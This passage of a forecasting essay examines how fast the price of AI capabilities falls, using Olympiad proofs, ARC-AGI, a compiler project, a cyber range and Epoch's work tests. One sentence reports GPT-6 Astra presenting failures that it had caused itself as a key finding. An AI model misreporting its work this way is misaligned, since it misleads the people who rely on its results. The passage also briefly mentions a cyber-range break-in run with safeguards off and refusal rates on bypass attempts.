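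The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) provides better evidence of a gold-level open model. Its graders gave no credit for a proof that was missing an essential step. GLM 5.2 averaged 20.7 points in its developer's agent and 32.0 in the AutoFyn harness. A forecaster can be fairly confident that open-weight models reached gold level within about a year of the first gold, but not that doing so cost 12 cents.

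The hardest problem, Problem 3, remained out of reach for longer. In the AutoFyn tests, the weaker models failed to solve it in all eighteen of their runs, whether they used AutoFyn or their developers' own coding agents. The Nemotron team kept its system running after the contest for another 890 GPU-hours. Independent mathematicians then gave its answer to Problem 6 four points, up from one, but the system made no progress on Problem 3. However, *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 proved formal versions of all six problems in a more elaborate workflow. As on ARC, the price of a good score fell before the price of solving the last few problems.

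A low-compute version of a method is easy to mistake for a low-compute way to get the same result. Kripner and Straka's NanoProof searches for proofs in much the same way as AlphaProof and used less than a ten-thousandth of the compute, but it solves only 50.8% of a standard set of formal problems, on which the best provers have reached 99.6%.

### Proofs that came without a bill

Systems similar to those tested on Olympiad problems soon went on to do research mathematics, which is a more useful test because few people need Olympiad answers. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, May 2026) describes an agent that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The agent solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per problem. A simpler agent solved the same nine but cost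 more on the hardest ones. Researchers were already using the system in fields from graph theory to quantum optics.

The quoted price may be per problem attempted or per problem solved. If it is $300 per attempt, the 353 problems cost about $106,000 in total, or nearly $12,000 per solution. OpenAI's mathematics release that October cost a broadly similar amount per full solution.

The most famous proofs have no published initial cost. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recounts that Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. Alpöge didn't disclose how much compute the work took, an omission Grey Enlightenment criticises in *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026). That title may well be right, but without a token count nobody outside Anthropic can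 say whether the proof cost $2,000 or $20 million.

Running times alone don't show how much a demonstration cost. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 built a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Converting that time into dollars requires knowing how many agents worked at once.

It is also hard to tell from proofs whether prices are falling, because a theorem needs proving only once. The relevant figure is the price of settling another question of similar difficulty, and no two open problems are equally hard. Forecasters can track this better with a fixed list of open problems and a fixed budget per problem than with individual successes.

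### A compiler for $20,000

In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reported that sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had written a C compiler in about two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler, which translates C code into machine instructions, ran to 100,000 lines and could build the Linux kernel. Costs are rarely published for large software projects.

At METR's rate of $120 an hour for a human engineer, the same money buys 167 hours, or about a month of work. No engineer could write such a program in a month, so the project cost less than human labor from the start.

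The compiler was affordable to build, but it was less useful than GCC, a free compiler that people have improved for decades. It produced slower programs than GCC, even with GCC's optimizations switched off, and couldn't fully replace it. A buyer would have compared it with that free product, not with the cost of writing a new compiler. The case also can't show how fast the cost is falling until someone publishes what the same job costs with a newer model.

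### A result that was cheap from the start

Some capabilities never go through a phase where they work only with a large amount of inference compute. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt to break into the network. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

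In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that the median cost was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access, so these prices do not apply to an attack on a well-defended company.

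One generation of models lacked the capability, and the next had it for a few hundred dollars. A forecaster who expected a costly demonstration to come first would have had no warning. Discounting the result for its cost makes no sense here, because even the first price was far below any plausible limit on what a serious attacker would pay.

The first recorded price for a task could often be low if older models fail at it at any price and a newer model does it efficiently. Costly demonstrations tend to occur when a model can barely do a task and its developer compensates by running many attempts.

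### Passing a test and doing the job

Low prices matter to an employer only if the work is good enough to use. Epoch AI tested this in October 2026 by giving six models 11 tasks of the kind its staff do, such as designing a chart, drafting a short research report or planning an experiment. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about the same background information as a new employee, and one attempt per task without human help (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

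The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that a 65% score still means the task failed, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

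Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six met Epoch's employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached the contractor standard in analysing a data centre.

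The November result is strong evidence against treating a benchmark score as a measure of usable work, but it doesn't show that usable work is far away. The best average rose by about 17 points in a month. An all-or-nothing standard also hides progress, because a model that improves from 65% to 95% still fails every task. It may then pass many of them within a few months.

Epoch removed basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. This is the clearest case here of a capability going straight into use. The task was small, mistakes were easy to see, and the people testing the model were the ones who needed the charts.

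More inference compute might not have helped the models on the tasks they failed, because generating more drafts helps little if a system can't identify the best one. In the research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts, reused existing ideas and preferred their own output to better human work.

### How far open and consumer models lag

A capability that only one company sells can stay expensive or restricted for as long as that company chooses. Open-weight models roughly limit how long this can last. In cybersecurity, AISI found that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. A test run of the same size cost between about $1.19 and $85, depending on the model.

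AISI warned that this lag might not hold for the big jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Epoch AI's October figures suggest that open models nearly closed that gap on schedule. The best of them, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, compared with 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview. The best closed models had reached 171 by then. Mantell and Stewart put the lag at six to seven months, but note that some scores rest on only a few tests.

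Open-weight models can still need a rack of expensive chips. For models that fit on a single consumer graphics card, Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) gives a lag of a year or less, based on four measures of general ability. SU-01 is consistent with that estimate. It matched the 2025 gold score after ten months, and its 30 billion parameters take up about 15 gigabytes at four bits each, which a good gaming card can hold.

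These lags were measured on benchmarks, which probably make small models look better than they are. Denain considers heavily distilled models more brittle and writes in the same Epoch AI article that distilled models tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks, but gives no measurements of this effect.

Epoch's work test provides some indirect support. The closed models did best on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, but the open-weight models struggled even with those. Changing the harness also moved GLM 5.2's score on the Olympiad problems by 11.3 points, compared with 2.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol, though Sol had less room to improve. Neither result isolates the effect of distillation, since open-weight models differ from closed ones in many other ways. But both suggest that a cheap model that can do a job takes longer to arrive than one that can match a score.

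### Why cheap capabilities go unused

Chips were still scarce in November 2026, and a method that uses thousands of GPU-hours per exam takes them away from other customers. A cluster of 10,000 chips could run the full Nemotron procedure only 50 times a day. Limited capacity is one reason such methods stay in the laboratory until a better model makes them unnecessary, even if a few customers would pay the full price.

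Even when their price isn't extreme, the best models can be too expensive for routine work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 already isn't worth its price for many tasks. For that reason, their benchmark leaves out industries such as government and real estate and concentrates on fields such as chip design and trading, where a slightly better answer can be worth a great deal.

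Developers hold some capabilities back for safety. Linford reports that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to all paying customers in November but kept Mythos 5.2, the same model without its guardrails, for vetted groups. *Path to Astra* says that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards, up from 59% for Sol. The $168 price on AISI's network is therefore not available to ordinary customers. Anyone forecasting misuse has to estimate separately how long the safeguards will work and when an open-weight model, to which no developer controls access, will reach the same level.

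Checking work can take longer than producing it. OpenAI's proof of the Yang–Mills problem, a famous question from particle physics, runs to 1,147 pages in its written version. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version in November, while the written one was still unreleased. Kripner and Straka expect human checking to become the main bottleneck as AI produces more code and proofs, and they see formal languages such as Lean as the way to avoid this. That works where people can state precisely what counts as correct. No such definition exists for Epoch's reports and charts, so a person still has to find and fix each mistake.

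Even correct output can create work that AI hasn't made cheaper. AI systems now find software flaws faster than organisations can safely repair them. Linford (2026) recounts in *Patching AI-found flaws becomes the new bottleneck* that bank executives and the US National Security Agency told Congress that rushed fixes for such flaws had caused outages. The price of finding a flaw can therefore fall tenfold without making banks safer much faster.

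These delays don't shrink at the same rate as inference prices. A forecaster estimating the date of widespread use has to add each delay that applies to the date when the score becomes cheap to achieve, except where the delay can overlap with the fall in price. For example, a company can train its reviewers while it waits for the price to fall, but it can't review work that no model can yet produce.

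### How much a handful of cases can support

The table lists the cases with at least a rough first date and includes ARC-AGI-1 for comparison. "Cheap" means a few dollars or less per task, except for the security test, where it means a few hundred dollars.

| Case | First result | Cheap equivalent | Delay | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad silver | July 2024, perhaps $12,000 to $48,000 a problem | By summer 2026, under $1 a problem for one run | Two years at most | Similar systems now work on open problems |
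| ARC-AGI-1 above 87% | December 2024, $4,560 a task | February 2026, $1.88 | 14 months | Little direct use for puzzles |
| Olympiad gold | July 2025, cost undisclosed | By summer 2026, under $1 a problem for one run | About a year at most | As for silver |
| C compiler | February 2026, $20,000 | No second bill to compare | Unknown | Not a full replacement for GCC |
| Zero Energy | Late 2026, $429 | The first result | None | Restricted by safeguards |
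| Riemann hypothesis | November 2026, cost undisclosed | Too early to judge | Unknown | The proof needs no repeat |

All three of the costly results that are more than a year old became cheap within two years, but three is a very small sample. Even if every costly result had a 63% chance of staying expensive, all three would become cheap about one time in twenty. The three also aren't independent, since two come from the same competition and all three involve short problems with clear standards of correctness.

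Selective reporting makes the record look even better. A company that matches a famous result for 12 cents writes a post about it, but nobody announces that a result costs as much as it did last year. Demonstrations that no one managed to repeat cheaply tend to drop out of discussion, and evaluators stop running the associated benchmarks, so a search for what became of costly results turns up the successes first.

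No old result in the table stayed expensive, but several recent results might. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution took 880,000 agent-hours, and no one has shown that a problem of that difficulty can be solved for a few thousand dollars. On ARC-AGI-3, no offline entry has come close to Astra's near-perfect score. These results are only months old, so it is too early to count them as failures or successes. Leaving them out would bias the sample towards fast cost declines, since only the quick cases have had time to finish.

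A fairer sample would include every costly result announced in a set period, such as the first quarter of 2026. Someone would record each result's cost and exact score, then check all of them at fixed intervals, whether or not cheap use had followed. Until such a list exists, the cases support a fairly narrow expectation that a costly result on short problems with checkable answers will probably have a cheap equivalent within one to two years. They provide almost no evidence about how soon long, open-ended work will become cheap, and the Epoch test is a reason to expect useful work to arrive later than the matching score.

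## Setting a date and writing the forecast

A forecast about a costly capability needs both the date when some system first shows the capability at any price and the date when the price falls below the affordability threshold. People who disagree about when AI will be able to do a job may only have different budgets in mind, and stating both dates helps them see this.

### When the capability first exists

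The forecaster already knows the first date if a costly demonstration has taken place. If none has, the forecaster has to estimate that date by extrapolating record scores from systems with no spending limit, which assumes that the largest budgets will keep growing.

Results pooled from many attempts can give early warning of higher single-run scores. In October 2025, the best score Epoch AI had seen in a single run of FrontierMath was 29%, but *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (Epoch AI, 2025) reports that models had solved 57% of the problems at least once. Epoch AI argues that future models are more likely to find the right idea reliably if current models can sometimes find it. By the end of the year, the best score had risen to 40.7%.

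The first demonstration may also be cheap, as GPT-6 Astra's break-in to AISI's test network was, so a forecast made before any demonstration should give some probability to the two dates being the same.

### From a price to a date

If a task costs *C* today and the price falls by a factor of *d* each year, it costs *C* ÷ *d*ᵗ after *t* years. Setting that equal to the threshold gives the wait:

gap in years = ln(current cost ÷ affordability threshold) ÷ ln(annual decline factor)

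Writing for Epoch AI in the February 2026 reply to Ord, Denain gave an example. Suppose the first AI that can perfectly copy the web interface of a complex economic model does so for $50,000. If the price falls tenfold a year, the job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. The table shows how long the price would take to reach $500 at other rates of decline.

| Annual decline factor | Calculation | Years from $50,000 to $500 |
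|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.61 ÷ 1.10 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 4.61 ÷ 2.30 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 4.61 ÷ 3.40 | 1.4 |
| 40 | 4.61 ÷ 3.69 | 1.2 |

The first three are the low, middle and high factors for cost per task. The last is the rate Epoch AI fitted to token prices for matching GPT-4's science score, so it is probably too fast for a long task like this one.

An error in the starting cost changes the date fairly little, and usually less than an error in the decline factor does. If the job cost $500,000, the date would move back by about two years at a decline factor of 3, one year at 10 and eight months at 30.

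A constant factor also leaves out the tendency of prices to fall more slowly as a capability ages. At the slowing rates Roodman and Bye found, a 100-fold fall takes about 1.4 years, the same as at a constant 30-fold a year. But a 1,000-fold fall takes about 2.7 years, compared with 2.0 at the constant rate, if prices keep falling 4.7-fold a year after the second year. The high factor is therefore too optimistic for very large falls.

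### From a date to a distribution

Since nobody knows the decline factor, a forecast should give a probability for each date. One simple way to do this is to give the factor a lognormal distribution with a median of 10 and an 80% chance of being between about 3 and 32.

The price may also never reach the threshold. The job may need a model above some minimum size, the developer may withhold the capability, or human checking may cost more than the threshold by itself. These possibilities need their own probability, *q*, because a low decline factor only delays the date. The chance that the capability is affordable within *t* years is then:

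P(affordable within *t* years) = (1 − *q*) × P(*d* ≥ (*C* ÷ *T*)^(1/*t*))

where *T* is the threshold.

There is little evidence for setting *q*. Only three of the costly results are more than a year old, and all three became cheap. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, gives a 1 in 5 chance that the next one won't. A value of 20% is reasonable for short problems with checkable answers, but *q* should be higher for long, open-ended work. The table uses 20% for Denain's example.

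| Years after the demonstration | Decline factor needed | Chance if the price gets there eventually | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 1.5 | 21.5 | 20% | 16% |
| 2 | 10 | 50% | 40% |
| 3 | 4.6 | 80% | 64% |
| 4 | 3.2 | 90% | 72% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 94% | 75% |

The date by which affordability is more likely than not moves from 2.0 years to about 2.3, and the overall chance never passes 80%.

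If the first demonstration hasn't happened yet, its date and cost are uncertain too. The forecaster can draw a first date, a first cost and a decline factor at random, calculate the second date, and repeat this a few thousand times. If the first cost drawn is below the threshold, the two dates are the same.

### A backtest on the o3 preview

For the o3 preview's ARC-AGI-1 result, the price had to fall 912-fold, from $4,560 a task to the $5 that ARC Prize said a person would cost. The table compares the formula's dates with the actual date.

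| Annual decline factor | Years from December 2024 | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2 | March 2029 |
| 10 | 3.0 | December 2027 |
| 40 | 1.8 | October 2026 |
| Actual | 1.1 | February 2026 |

Even the most optimistic of the three forecasts was almost nine months late.

Changing the threshold or the score wouldn't have helped much. GPT-5.2 Pro would have met a $12 limit only two months earlier. Vahdati and colleagues also list Gemini 3 Deep Think at 96% for $7.17, so a much higher score was nearly as cheap by then. The uncertain starting cost could have made the forecast worse. If cost falls by a factor of 10 each year, the estimate people worked out in December 2024, $3,420, gives a wait of 2.8 years, and the March 2025 estimate of $34,200 gives 3.8 years.

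The price had to fall about 420-fold a year to reach $5 by that February. The distribution used for Denain's example gives a decline that fast less than one chance in 50,000, so its range was far too narrow for this case, even though it looks wide for ordinary price declines.

The main reason was the 1,024 samples per puzzle. If we start instead from the preview's six-sample run, at $27 a task, a factor of 10 predicts a price of $5 in September 2025. That run scored lower, but the actual date fell between the dates predicted from the two starting points.

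ARC-AGI-2 offers a second, rougher test. In the last quarter of 2025, ARC Prize verified a harness from Poetiq, an AI start-up, that repeatedly refines a model's answers. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, the harness raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% at $0.81 a task to 54% at $31. If the cost of a given score falls by a factor of 10 a year, it should take 1.5 years to fall from $31 to $1, or one year if the factor is 30. But it took five months at most. *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, scored 77.1% at $0.96 a task.

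In both cases, someone had used an expensive procedure with a model that could almost do the task, and a better model soon made the procedure unnecessary. On other benchmarks, a forecaster should keep the middle factor but give more weight to very fast price falls when a result relied on many samples or a costly harness. Suppose there is a 25% chance that a better model will remove the need for the expensive procedure, and a 50% chance that, if it does, the price will fall below the threshold within a year. In Denain's example, the chance of a $500 price within a year then rises from under 1% to about 10%.

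### Extrapolating only from systems within a budget

A forecaster can also estimate the second date without using the decline factor. To do this, the forecaster finds the best score available at each past date for no more than, say, $1 a task, fits a trend to those scores, and reads off when the trend reaches the target.

The choice of trend can change the forecast by months, as the log-odds trends from Gundlach and colleagues show. Suppose the best system within budget scores 60% on a test like GPQA Diamond and the target is 80%, which requires a rise of 0.98 in log-odds. At the constant-cost rate of 0.68 a year, that takes 17 months. The record-setters' rate is higher, at 1.00 a year, because they include models that cost more, and using it would give 12 months.

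The budget should be in dollars if the question is about affordability, because limits in other units may not control the cost. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a rule that stops an agent on each level after five times as many moves as the median human needed. ARC Prize adopted the rule because full tests of expensive models cost tens of thousands of dollars. GPT-6 Astra's runs in the standard harness still cost at least $26,098.

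The method works badly with only a few points to fit. On ARC-AGI-2, the known scores for under $1 include Gemini 3 Pro's 31% in late 2025 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 77.1% a few months later. A line through those two points on the log-odds scale passes 99% before the end of summer 2026, but the highest score at any price in ARC Prize's list of results in late November was 95.8%.

### Separate forecasts for low and high effort

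*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) comes close to forecasting both dates. It gives separate predictions for low and high elicitation. Elicitation is the work that goes into getting the best performance out of a model through its harness, tools and prompts.

The low forecast used results from 17 models run in one simple harness, with no repeated sampling and at most 50 messages and 2 million tokens per run. The high forecast also included the best results from public leaderboards. The same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fixed about 33% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified with the simple harness and 62.2% with the best public one.

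The forecasting method extends the trend in the best models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers, and converts the ratings into benchmark scores. In tests on past data, it typically missed the leading models' scores by about 10 percentage points, although some test periods lasted only two months.

Between November 2024 and January 2025, AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, surveyed 421 people about some of the same benchmarks. Epoch AI later compared the survey's median forecasts with the results. The table combines both sets of forecasts. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, a score of 1 matches a human expert's reference solution.

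| Benchmark | Best score given to respondents before o3 | Low-effort forecast, January 2026 | High-effort forecast, January 2026 | Survey median, end of 2025 | Result, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.73 | None | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | None | None | 60% | 72.6% |
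| FrontierMath | 2% | None | None | 40% | 40.7% |

The high-effort forecast was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method left out the recent growth in inference compute and might be too conservative. They had also noted that few people had tried hard to raise Cybench scores, so even the best public results were a low starting point.

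The records in the last column aren't a fair test of the low-effort forecasts. A fair test would run late-2025 models in the same simple harness with the same limits. RE-Bench is a partial exception, because its forecast had no high-effort version. Pimpale and colleagues expected a score of 1 around December 2026, and a model passed that score about a year earlier, still within their 95% interval of August 2025 to May 2033.

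They also estimated when agents would reach 90%. On SWE-bench Verified, the high-effort date was March 2026 and the low-effort date January 2028, almost two years later. On Cybench, the gap was only six months. These gaps resemble the wait between a costly result and a cheap one, but part of each gap comes from better prompts and tools, which may cost nothing extra to run.

### How well the survey respondents did

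The survey medians were very close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, somewhat high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on the other two. An outdated starting figure may have contributed to the Cybench error. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) say in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that they told respondents the best score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45% with o1.

Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On each of the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the result, which is good calibration. For the combined revenue of three AI companies, only 58% did. The median revenue forecast was $16 billion and the result was $30.4 billion, so the good forecasts on benchmarks didn't extend to revenue.

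The FrontierMath forecasts show how a record set with a lot of inference compute can distort a forecast. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the best reported score jumped from 2% to about 25%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it. Forecasters on the Metaculus question *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) overshot by more. In February 2025 their median was 65.7%, and the middle half of their forecasts ran from 52% to 78.5%, although there were only 15 of them.

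Part of the overshoot probably came from mixing two kinds of test. The 25% figure was OpenAI's own, while Epoch AI settled the question with its own runs, which often give lower scores. Epoch's best score for o3 was 18.7%, so a forecaster who extrapolated from OpenAI's figure started too high.

One year of accurate forecasts is limited evidence that the next year's will be accurate. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the benchmark forecasts had been somewhat too high. Cotra's 2026 forecast of the time horizon on software tasks already looked too low by early March, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

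### Which questions limited cost

Some of AI Digest's questions limited cost. The rules appear in *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, a copy of the survey question on the prediction-market site Manifold. An AI system counted only if its computation cost no more than the wages of a person doing the same task equally well. The rules also banned using the answer key to pick the best of many attempts, because mathematicians don't get that help.

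These rules affected which results AI Digest accepted. Binksmith and colleagues counted a RE-Bench result in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 128 attempts at each problem, because the attempts cost an estimated $1,300, less than human experts would. They marked o3's FrontierMath score as unconfirmed because nobody knew whether the run had cost more than a person would. They excluded o3's 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified because it was the best of five attempts.

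By contrast, Manifold's 2025 question *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, which covered the hardest problems in the set, required a single attempt but set no cost limit. A result would have counted even if the model had used $10,000 of compute per problem.

AI Digest's 2026 version of that question does have a limit. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* explains how to calculate it. The judge estimates what a person would charge to solve each problem and ranks the problems from cheapest to most expensive. If the AI solves 40% of them, the judge adds up the human cost of the cheapest 40%, plus the cost of the most expensive problem in that group for each problem the AI failed.

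Suppose there are ten problems that would cost $100, $200 and so on up to $1,000 for a person to solve. An AI that solves four is allowed to spend $100 + $200 + $300 + $400 + 6 × $400 = $3,400, or $340 per problem. An AI that solves eight is allowed to spend $520 per problem. Raising the limit with the score makes sense for comparing AI with people, but the forecaster then has to predict both. Estimating human costs for such hard problems also takes a lot of judgement. A fixed dollar limit is easier to forecast and to check.

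### Writing a cost clause

A question with a fixed limit might read as follows:

Before 1 January 2028, will ARC Prize publish a verified score of at least 95% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games, from a run costing no more than $200 in total? The cost covers every token the provider bills for, including failed and repeated requests, at the provider's public list price on the day of the run. A score from either of ARC Prize's harnesses counts, but a score from a harness built for the benchmark does not.

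Each part of the clause settles a possible dispute.

| Part | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Benchmark and task set | Public games are easier than semi-private ones |
| Score | A point or two can change the price many times over |
| Maximum cost | Without one, a very expensive run counts |
| Which run and which requests | The same system can cost twice as much on another run |
| Whose prices, on what day | A list price can change before the leaderboard does |
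| Harness | Settings can change both the score and the cost |
| Deadline | A test may come out months after the model |

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) shows why the clause should mention failed requests. Its system cost $38.99 a task in the official test and $19.69 in the developer's own run on public puzzles. Even in the cheaper run, 84% of the requests to GPT-5.2 failed. The paper suggests that failures were at least as common in the official test and that repeated requests raised the cost. A limit of $25 a task would have excluded the official result but not the developer's.

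Prices can also change between a test and the deadline. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% on 30 July 2026, but ARC Prize's data didn't yet include the cut on 6 August, according to *BDH-CQ* (2026). At low effort, the model cost 4 cents per ARC-AGI-1 task on ARC Prize's figures and 0.8 cents at the new price. A forecasting question with a limit of one cent per task would have had two defensible answers that week, depending on which price was used.

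François Chollet has suggested a usable rule for harnesses. In remarks quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that every customer can use. The FrontierMath question had no such rule, and traders on Manifold argued at length over whether to count OpenAI's score of 32% for o3-mini. OpenAI had used its own harness, and Epoch AI had measured less than half that score.

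In September 2026, the cheapest run to score at least 95% cost $17,332. For the example question, that price must fall 87-fold in 16 months, or about 29-fold a year. Assuming a median fall of 10-fold a year and a 20% chance that the price never falls that far, the probability is about 10%. Prices on ARC tests have fallen unusually fast, so a median of 30-fold is more suitable, which raises the probability to about 42%. Five newer models had also passed 95% by late November, but ARC Prize's list of results doesn't give their costs. The starting price may therefore already be lower, so 45% is a reasonable forecast.

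### Common errors and their signs

A forecaster can easily adjust for cost twice when the parts of a forecast come from different sources. Suppose a trend fitted to systems costing under $1 a task reaches the target score in mid-2028. That date is already when the score becomes available at that price, so adding a two-year wait for prices to fall would wrongly give mid-2030.

| Error | Sign | Correction |
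|---|---|---|
| Discounting twice | The forecast adds a waiting time to a trend that already has a cost limit | Allow for cost only once |
| Using token prices for whole tasks | The source gives dollars per million tokens | Use a decline factor for cost per task |
| Applying a benchmark's decline to general work | The factor comes from puzzles or exams, and the forecast is about jobs | Lean towards the low factor and add the cost of checking |
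| Treating repeated sampling as a lasting cost | The result used hundreds of attempts per task | Calculate a second date from a run with few attempts |
| Comparing different harnesses | The starting score and the deciding score come from different testers | Start from the tester who will settle the question |
| Starting from an outdated price | The cost has no date, or comes from another model's price | Reprice the original token count |

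Using token prices instead of task costs can shift a forecast date by well over a year. In Denain's example, the wait is 1.2 years if costs fall 40-fold a year, the rate for token prices, but 2.9 years if the cost of the whole task falls only fivefold a year.

Applying a benchmark's price decline to general work can shift the date further. A model could match the $50,000 system on a web design test for $500 and still produce an interface with mistakes that an economist has to find and fix. A forecast about the finished interface should therefore use the price of an accepted result, including the cost of the economist's time.
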